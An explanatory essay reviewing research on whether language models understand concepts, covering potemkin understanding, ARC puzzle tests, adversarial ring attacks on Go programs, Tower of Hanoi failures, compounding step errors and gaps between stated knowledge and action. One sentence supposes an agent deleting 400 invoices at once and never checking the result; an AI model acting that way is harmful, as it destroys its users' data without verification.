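Teachers often treat a good definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out formally when a few good answers justify that conclusion. They let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation, f, labels each piece of text valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone", S, is a smallest possible set of texts for which the following is true:

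if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Only a person who understands the concept can get all of S right. Such sets can exist because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

A model's interpretation of a concept may lie outside F_h, the set of interpretations people might hold. The model could then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades. Exams written for people are therefore reliable tests of a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do.

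They used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them.

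The first figure is on a different scale from the other two. A model that guesses whether an example fits will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The other two figures are ordinary error rates, so 0.40 means 40%. (The text that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings has 0.44 for the first figure, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

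In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When the researchers asked, it agreed that the two words don't rhyme.

A blog post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The physics students who could solve circuit equations but misjudged the bulbs show that the objection is reasonable. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated it by requiring a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that its later answers improved only modestly. The post points out that the researchers tested no people on the same questions. They give a few examples of mistakes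 that people who understand the concept supposedly wouldn't make, but these can't show how often people would fail. The post also calls the doubled figures misleading, though it wrongly halves all three.

The tasks also require more than understanding the concept. A game theory task might require a table of payoffs with no repeated numbers, in which one player's best choice has a specified value. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of these tasks, possibly because of the numerical requirements. In psychology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it produced or edited examples of biases, but it disagreed with a panel of psychologists about 31% of the time on whether Reddit posts showed a bias. That judgment is partly a matter of opinion for a bias like "naive cynicism".

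A separate test avoids that problem because it needs no outside judges. Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a new conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so about 1.5% of the time. This is good evidence that some models apply concepts inconsistently, and that not all language models share this inconsistency.

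### Tests of newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) combined potemkin tests with ARC puzzles and tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. These are now easy enough for the best models that Chollet's organisation has moved on to harder sets, including the interactive ARC-AGI-3. For each puzzle, a model had to use the rule in five ways: write a program that carries it out, judge which of five pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

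The five models produced the right grid for 63–89% of the puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21–58% of them. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the ordinary test, 24 points below Claude, but the two passed all five tests about equally often.

Random mistakes explain much of the drop. A model that passes each test 90% of the time, with random mistakes, will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To see whether using different tests matters, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when given one test five times. Without the test of inventing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures the five tests uncover therefore seem to come from unreliability, which repeating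 one test would also have uncovered.

The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have programmed correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. That percentage adds little, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The more interesting finding is that the same model can write the right rule and then break it. But each test was a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have found a different one. GPT-5.4 passed every test on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were common to both. A person who has worked out a rule usually remembers it for the next question. Showing a model its own correct program during the other tests would reveal whether it can apply a rule it has already found.

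PotARCin also includes 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. They had particular trouble with wrong grids made by people, accepting 47–71% of them as correct. These grids often come from a rule close to the intended one, so accepting them suggests that the models had only a rough idea of the rule. At least one of the two or three colleagues who tried each new puzzle solved it, but nobody measured how often people pass all five tests.

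A smaller study, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), tested the models on physics instead of puzzles. It describes a world where quantities decay exponentially every second, unlike in ordinary physics. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the test as a whole in all 15 runs. Typically, a model named the invented law correctly but then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics.

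### The Go programs that could not see a ring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays much better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, reports that it loses to a simple strategy. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it because KataGo doesn't defend it in time.

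Wang and colleagues found the strategy by training a second program to beat KataGo. This program won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. It could still win when KataGo searched ten million positions. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the strategy without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

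In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of fixing the weakness. KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers, which beat the strongest network from December 2023 in 65% of games when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. One of these attackers beat a stronger network from May 2024 in 56% of games, even when that network searched 65,536 positions per move.

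Next, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. At normal search levels, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had met, usually in more than 95% of games. The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the final version at 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, also used a ring and won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move.

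Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, to test whether the original design caused the weakness. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself may learn to judge whether a group is safe in a way that works in its own games but fails badly for rings.

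They conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature of the game that amateurs learn easily. The evidence comes from the programs' play, so it can't rule out that KataGo represents rings but misjudges them. But the failed repairs are better evidence of a missing concept than the original defeats. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training, then lost to rings that differed slightly in size, position and what was inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person who knows how to defend.

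### Whether an unintended rule can be a valid way of understanding

An unintended rule that fits every demonstration isn't obviously a mistake. A model that receives a grid of digits, for example, has no obvious reason to ignore their numerical order. Millière and Rathkopf's objection to "mechanistic chauvinism" supports this view, since they count a general method as competence even if people don't use it. Beger and colleagues partly agree. They don't call the unintended rules incorrect, and they note that people sometimes want AI to find patterns a human wouldn't, as in research on proteins.

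The reply is more convincing for some rules than for others. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. A mathematician might well define "outside" in a similar way. But Gemini applied the test to each cell separately, so a solid magenta square three cells wide in such a black area would lose its outer cells and keep its centre. A small correction would make this a general method. The rule that sorts colours by number can't be repaired in this way, because it doesn't depend on which cell is in the middle.

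A rule can also describe a real pattern and still be the wrong rule for the task. Suppose a clerk has to file invoices by supplier, notices that each supplier uses a different colour of paper, and files them by colour. Every invoice will be in the right place until a supplier changes its paper. But if the clerk thinks his job is to sort by colour, he has misunderstood it even while the filing is correct. Similarly, Claude's sorting rule shows that it found a pattern in the rows of colours, but not that it knew what the puzzle was about.

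The reply doesn't work for Go. The rules of the game determine whether a ring is captured, regardless of what people expect, and a program that misjudges this loses.

### Testing cases where the rules disagree

The best way to find out which rule a system uses is to give it cases where the candidate rules predict different answers. Ordinary tests often contain too few of them. If two rules disagree on a fraction *d* of all possible cases, the chance that a random test of *n* cases includes at least one disagreement is

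1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With 100 cases, the chance is 63% if *d* = 0.01 but less than 10% if *d* = 0.001. Rings that KataGo misjudges are so rare in normal play that researchers had to train a program to look for them.

A researcher could repaint the row in the middle-colour puzzle as 8, 1, 4. An answer of 1 would suggest that the model relies on position, whatever rule it stated, and an answer of 4 would suggest that it sorts the numbers. Any other answer would suggest a third rule or a slip. The researcher should also repaint some rows so that both rules still give the same answer. If the model gets those right and fails only where the rules disagree, unfamiliar colours can't be the reason for its failures.

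The new cases must also be ones a solver could reasonably be expected to handle. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. Another researcher's program extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on cases from this broader collection, only about 3% were correct. They don't treat that as a sign of poor understanding, because a solver who has seen only the original grids has little reason to think of regions.

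Repainting the row shows which rule the model used, but not whether it could have found the intended one. To test that, the researcher can add a demonstration that rules out sorting and see whether the model switches to the middle colour in new rows. If it does, it had the concept available but applied a different rule at first. If it replaces sorting with another rule about numbers, and does so again after each correction, it probably doesn't have the concept.

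## Correct plans that fail when carried out

On ConceptARC, o3 often stated the right rule for a puzzle and then drew the wrong grid. Long tasks give a system many more chances to make that kind of mistake, because a slip at any step can spoil the result. If a model solves a short version of a puzzle but fails a longer version with the same rules, it may never have understood the puzzle, or it may have known what to do and slipped while doing it. In 2025, AI researchers publicly disagreed about which of these explains why language models fail at the Tower of Hanoi.

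### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on top of a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the player must get all the others onto the spare peg, and afterwards must move them all again to put them back on top. The shortest solution for N disks therefore contains two solutions for N − 1 disks and one extra move:

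moves(N) = 2 × moves(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, five disks take at least 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so someone who understands it for four disks knows how to move ten.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model had to list every move, and a program checked the list, accepting solutions with more moves than necessary. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and fell to almost zero for larger towers. Versions of the same models without the extra reasoning collapsed sooner. Near the point of collapse, the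 reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well within their limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The same thing happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps, and concluded that they lack reasoning abilities that generalise to harder problems.

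### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the models might know the solution but be unable to write it out within their token limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) summarises and tests this argument.

A single list of moves is too short to cause the problem. At about five tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes roughly 1,300 tokens. But the prompt told the models to include the complete list whenever they explored a possible solution, and a model that rewrote the whole list after every move would need about 5 × 255² tokens, or 325,000. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. The models still collapsed, and the limit never cut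 off an answer, so they can't have been rewriting the whole list after every move.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the critics by pointing out that the first wrong move comes early. It typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten, whereas a model that runs out of space should go wrong near the end.

The critics were right that the original tests of River Crossing, another of the puzzles, included impossible cases. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't cross. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these cases but added that most models had already failed with three pairs, a case that takes only 11 moves.

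When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable river crossings, it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 moves, but they can all follow one pattern: two pairs row over, then one pair rows back to fetch the next. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a smaller puzzle with very few solutions. Gemini could evidently write a long list of moves without a mistake when it had little to keep track of. The Tower of Hanoi requires more tracking, because whether a move is legal depends on where the other disks are.

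The same researchers asked Gemini for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. They ran ten attempts at each size with one model, and concluded that the length of the output wasn't the main obstacle. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't rule out slips as the cause, because all 255 moves for eight disks have to be correct whether the model writes them in one answer or fifty.

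### How small error rates add up

A different explanation is that the models knew the method and made occasional mistakes in applying it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, defend this view with a simple calculation. Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability p, that this probability never changes, and that the system never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. The length of task, H, that it completes with probability s is

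H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If a system completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, the longest task it has a 50% chance of completing is H = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. The second system can do tasks about ten times as long as the first, although most people would call them equally good if they saw only their scores of 99% and 99.9% on a test of single steps.

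Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives the following chances of a perfect solution.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |

A player who understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but made a mistake in one move out of a hundred would appear to collapse at seven or eight disks. Half of the player's attempts would go wrong within the first 69 moves, whether the tower had eight disks or twelve. The early errors that Shojaee and colleagues cite are therefore good evidence against a token limit, but they are not evidence against occasional slips. The fact that supplying the algorithm didn't help isn't evidence against slips either, because a system that already knew the method would gain nothing from being given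 it.

Some results fit the calculation less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which implies an error rate well below 1% per move. With ten disks it got past move 100 before its first error, but with twelve it failed before move 50. Its error rate evidently wasn't constant, and larger towers seem to have made each move harder. Accumulated slips also can't explain why the same model failed an 11-move river crossing when it could complete the 31 moves needed for five disks.

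Randomness in how the model chooses each token did not cause these slips. Shojaee and colleagues removed it from DeepSeek-R1, and the model still failed with eight disks. With the normal setting, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. Even without randomness, a model can still get a disk's position wrong.

### Supplying the knowledge and the plan

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models must have known the right plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because they followed it correctly for many moves. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the solution for eight disks begins with the solution for seven, with two of the pegs swapped. A model that had memorised a shorter solution could also get many moves right at the start.

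A task that needs no planning makes it possible to study execution by itself. In one such task, the prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs, and the word it receives determines each step. This brings understanding close to 100% in the formula that splits a score into understanding and execution, so almost any failure has to come from execution.

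All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly available models in this experiment, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although they had no more knowledge and the individual steps were no harder for the smaller ones. If Qwen3-32B had stayed 99% accurate on each turn, its chance of an error-free run would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

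One possible cause is that models do worse as the text in front of them gets longer. Another is that a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and then checked the model's answer at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

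When the history contained only correct answers, the smaller models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself reduced their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfect. But in both groups, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, but language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes may be another mistake.

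When Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer did so, earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy, which stayed the same at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. One explanation is that their training rewards right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without this training, which supports the second explanation. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or to check their answers did not solve the problem.

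Reasoning also let models do many more steps in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. GPT-5, which reasons first, could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini about one in 540. But numbers can be added in any order, so these figures may be too optimistic for tasks where each step depends on the one before.

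The running total shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has almost nothing left to understand, though this may not be what happened with the disks.

### Letting the environment keep track of the disks

If the models had a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but repeatedly made errors tracking the disks, they should do better when a program tracks the disks for them. Su and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without extended reasoning. The models moved one disk at a time by sending commands to a program, which rejected illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one.

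The models failed with fewer disks than when they had to write out the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves. In this puzzle the current position determines the best next move, so a model that could apply the method had all the information it needed. Su and colleagues conclude that the models were following familiar patterns instead of reasoning, and that writing the solution in one go had let them rely on solutions memorised in training.

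Moving in circles is the best evidence in the dispute that some failures were more than slips, because occasional bookkeeping errors don't look like that. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns at the puzzle, in most attempts the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without making progress. The evidence is still thin, because Su and colleagues ran each test once and didn't tell the models the method. Their models could also see all their earlier moves, and Sinha and colleagues had found that models without extended reasoning tend to repeat their own earlier mistakes when they can see them. A model that knew the method might have started to go in circles for that reason.

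### A correct program that the model could not run

A model with access to a computer can write down a method as a program and leave the computer to carry it out. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, used this to separate having a method from executing it. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.)

The puzzle uses a hidden formula made up of many terms. Each term has a switch and three inputs from a set of twelve, and it is true when all four are on. The formula's output is 1 if an odd number of terms are true and 0 otherwise. A model receives the first terms of the formula and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and it has to find the three inputs in the next term. It can work out what the known terms contribute to each output, cancel that contribution, and look for the three inputs that explain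 what is left. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six of ten. With 255 known terms and still no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved one puzzle out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved none. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 44 of the 46 puzzles it completed at that size, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49 of 50.

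Writing a program might have led the models to the right method, or seeing its output might have prompted them to reconsider a wrong answer. To test this, the researchers took two small Qwen3 reasoning models that had just solved a puzzle with 31 known terms by running a program. They left the program and its output in the conversation, told the models that they could no longer run code, and gave them new examples for the next term. The models had one attempt and three chances to revise it. Both did about as well as guessing. In 500 trials, the smaller model was right 0.2% of the time at first and never after its revisions, and the larger one was right 0.4% of the time.

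The models had a correct method in front of them, detailed enough for a computer to follow, but could not carry it out themselves. With 32 known terms and 32 examples, there are 1,024 combinations to check, although the switch rules out about half of them immediately. A model with 99.9% accuracy per check would get all of the remaining 512 right only about 60% of the time.

The researchers ran this experiment only on small models. The frontier models' results fit the same explanation, but they don't separate the ability to run a program from the ability to write one. Having a program in the conversation also doesn't show that a model understands it. The model could have put the program together from familiar pieces of code without being able to say why cancelling the known terms works, and no one asked the models to explain this.

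### Household chores and websites

Bad plans are harder to tell from bad execution on physical and on-screen tasks, because several plans may work and the surroundings may change along the way. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by testing each part of the job separately, using existing data or other programs to supply the rest. They gave 18 language models household tasks in two simulators and scored four abilities: turning an instruction into a precise goal, breaking the goal into smaller ones, choosing a sequence of actions, and stating what each action requires and changes.

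For the instruction to clean the fridge, the first test checks whether the model can state that the fridge must end up without stains. The test of action sequences gives the model that goal and asks for the steps to reach it, such as soaking a cloth first. When reading goals, models sometimes included an intermediate step in the goal, such as opening the freezer when the task was to drink water. When choosing actions, they left out steps that people seldom mention, such as standing up before walking or opening a cupboard before taking something out. The researchers report that 45.2% of the errors or attempts they analysed involved sequences that could not be carried out, including 19.5% with a missing step and 14.2% with an unnecessary one.

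The models also had different strengths, which a single success rate would have hidden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at reading goals in one simulator, while Mistral Large did well at choosing actions in the other. But choosing a sequence of actions is still planning, so a missing step doesn't show that a model understood the task and made a mistake in carrying it out. The model may not have known that a person has to stand up before walking. The fourth test helps because models have to list an action's requirements. If a model lists standing as a requirement for walking and then leaves it out of the sequence, it didn't omit the step out of ignorance. These models are now well behind the leading ones, and the work is useful today mainly for its design.

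In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans for household tasks, two sets of web tasks and a set of software repairs. Each model then worked in an ordinary agent harness, choosing one action at a time with its plan still in the prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order. On three of the four sets, agents did so in only 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On WebArena, one of the web sets, they did so in 42–68% of runs. Agents followed household plans of four or five steps in 37–50% of runs, and plans of six or seven steps in 5–21%.

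These percentages are rough because the program agreed only weakly with two people who judged 100 of the runs, and the two people agreed no better with each other. An agent may also have a good reason to depart from its plan. If it planned to look for a mug in three cupboards and finds it in the first, it should skip the other two.

Having a written plan changed success rates only slightly. On household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 44% of the time without a written plan and 48% with one. On the web tasks in Mind2Web, all three models did slightly worse with a plan. Oota and colleagues also tested harnesses that forced DeepSeek-V4 to follow a plan on household tasks. Its success rate rose to 56% with a harness that simply made it write a complete plan and follow it, 84% with one that divided the task into smaller goals, and 92% with one that tried several plans and picked the best result.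 Most of the improvement therefore came from better ways of organising the work, and only a little from sticking to the plan.

### Whether carrying out a procedure is part of understanding it

Shojaee and colleagues barred their models from using tools because they wanted to test reasoning. They cite the Chinese Room to argue that a system can use a tool well without understanding the problem. They compare a model that asks for tools to a student who complains about doing integration by hand when software could give the answer. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands.

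The comparison works for software that already contains the method. It works less well for a student who writes the software, since the student then has to supply the method. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common enough that a model can reproduce one from memory, but Koplow, Galanti and Poggio generated their formulas at random, so a model is unlikely to have memorized programs for them. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tests with tools are more informative when the model has to develop a program itself. They also doubt that a model which can't perform a series of steps reliably could write complex code. The small Qwen3 models are a counterexample, at least for short programs. Without running code, they did no better than chance on the longer puzzles, but the larger reasoning model was almost perfect when it could run the code it wrote.

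Even so, execution can't be completely separate from understanding. Someone who can recite the rules of long multiplication but can't multiply 23 by 14 with pencil and paper doesn't understand them. Someone who gets 23 × 14 right but gets the product of two twelve-digit numbers wrong has probably just made a slip. Understanding a procedure seems to require being able to carry it out correctly in short cases that include every kind of step, but it doesn't require completing hundreds of steps without a mistake.

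By that standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with five disks are reasonable evidence that it understood the Tower of Hanoi, though it could also have memorised the 31-move solution. Its failures with ten disks barely weaken that evidence. Its failure to get three pairs across a river is much stronger evidence against understanding, because that puzzle takes only 11 moves, too few for length to explain the failure.

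How a system handles its mistakes is also evidence of whether it understands a task. A person who understands the disk puzzle and notices a large disk on top of a small one knows there has been a mistake and can correct it. On the harder puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude often settled on a wrong solution early and spent the rest of its reasoning on it. Because diagnosing errors is a sign of understanding, this counts against the model more than the original mistake does. But it isn't decisive, because checking 255 moves takes as much bookkeeping as making them, and a model that loses track of the disks the first time may do so again.

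Understanding what success at a task depends on also includes knowing that a long series of steps is likely to contain a mistake. A bookkeeper who knows she loses her place in long columns adds them twice or uses a calculator, because she knows the total depends on every line. An agent that deletes 400 invoices in one go and never checks the result has missed something about the task, even if it could explain perfectly what a duplicate is.

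## Correct beliefs that do not guide the action

Language models sometimes correctly state what is going on in a task, or even which action is best, and then do something else. This knowing-doing gap can appear in a task with a single step, so it is different from losing one's place in a long procedure. A doctor would show a similar gap if she correctly diagnosed a bacterial infection and then prescribed only a painkiller. She may not know that antibiotics treat the infection, she may know it but not think of it while writing the prescription, or she may think of it and still prescribe the painkiller out of habit.

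Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, trace the idea to two 2024 studies, by Paglieri and colleagues and by Ruoss and colleagues, in which language models played games such as Atari titles and grid puzzles. The models could describe the task or the consequences of their moves but still played badly. This is only weak evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, because someone can know how a game works without knowing the best move in a position. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap on a simpler problem, where a known rule gives the best move.

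### A model that works out the best button and presses another

In the problem, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit, a player faces a row of buttons. Each button pays a random amount around its own average, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. Pressing the button that has paid best so far is tempting, but a button the player has hardly tried may be better. A well-known rule, the upper confidence bound, deals with this by giving each button a score. In its standard form, the score is

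score = average payment so far + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of presses so far, n is how many of them were on this button, and c sets how much weight uncertainty gets. An untried button counts as having the highest score, so the rule tries every button at least once.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a language model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted the model as knowing what to do if it correctly worked out which button had the highest score, which it did 87% of the time. But it pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% (64% in the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The 21% may be a share of all presses or only of those that followed a correct calculation. If it is a share of all presses, the model pressed the right button after 24% of its correct calculations. Either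 way, it acted on its correct answer no more than about a quarter of the time.

Once a player has tried every button, the best button overall is also the best of those tried. Given the definitions, the 58% must therefore come from moments when at least one button was still untried and the model avoided it. Other results fit this. With ten buttons, Gemma2 27B typically tried only six or seven. When the researchers made the model begin by trying every button, it performed nearly as well as the rule. It could evidently choose well among buttons it had tried, but it rarely acted on its own conclusion to try a new one.

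Schmied and colleagues also trained two smaller versions of Gemma2 on many bandit games, reinforcing the reasoning that led to higher rewards. Both versions then got higher rewards, and the smallest tried more of the buttons. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence for this is indirect, because they scored knowing and doing in the largest model but report training results for the smaller ones. A model might also learn to explore more without following its own calculations any more closely.

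The researchers also trained a model to imitate the rule's choices. It earned about as much as the rule whether or not the training examples included written calculations, so a model can follow a rule without writing it down.

### STOCKTAKE

A bandit player can find the best button with a short calculation. In most jobs the best action is harder to calculate, and a bad result may mean either that the agent misread the situation or that it read the situation correctly and responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a test that tries to separate these two failures.

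An agent runs the ordering desk of an electronics importer for 26 weeks and has to keep the total cost as low as possible. Customers want roughly 20 units a week. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15, arrives the following week and is limited to 20 units at a time. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each unit a customer wants but can't get costs $20.

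Six hidden factors affect the business: demand, the supplier's health, freight rates, port congestion, the quality of each batch, and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only indirect signs of them, such as how many days ships are waiting for a berth. Some of these signs are misleading. Canal traffic falls just as far in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure, and the supplier's scorecard is always one grade too high. The agent must write down its reasons before placing each week's order, so every run produces 26 statements of what it thought was happening.

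Nothing the agent does affects the hidden events. Deb and Krishnan can therefore put different policies through exactly the same 26 weeks, and they use two reference policies as yardsticks. The simpler one ignores the symptoms and orders whatever brings the units in stock and in transit up to a fixed target:

target = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

Here μ is the average weekly demand, σ is its usual variation, L is the number of weeks the stock has to cover, and z is a safety margin based on the costs of holding stock and of running out.

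The stronger reference policy keeps a probability for each possible state of each hidden factor and updates it every week by Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses, from a small set of actions, the one with the lowest average cost. It receives the same weekly information as the agent. Many earlier tests compared agents with a policy that could see the hidden facts, so an agent might do worse just because it lacked that information.

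An agent's skill score is 0 if it costs as much as the simple rule and 1 if it costs as much as the stronger policy. In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the stronger policy averaged $6,932, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539:

skill = (9101 − 8539) ÷ (9101 − 6932) = 562 ÷ 2169 = 0.26

Claude captured about a quarter of the saving that was available from reading the symptoms well.

Four models each played 50 versions of the 26 weeks. Another language model read their weekly statements and recorded which factors they named as current problems.

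| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule | Ran out in problem weeks it diagnosed | Ran out in problem weeks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |

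The models detected nearly the same share of problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse than a rule that doesn't use symptoms. DeepSeek's average is somewhat misleading because a minority of very expensive runs pulled it down; its median skill was 0.15. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models struggle mainly with deciding what to do, not with working out what is happening.

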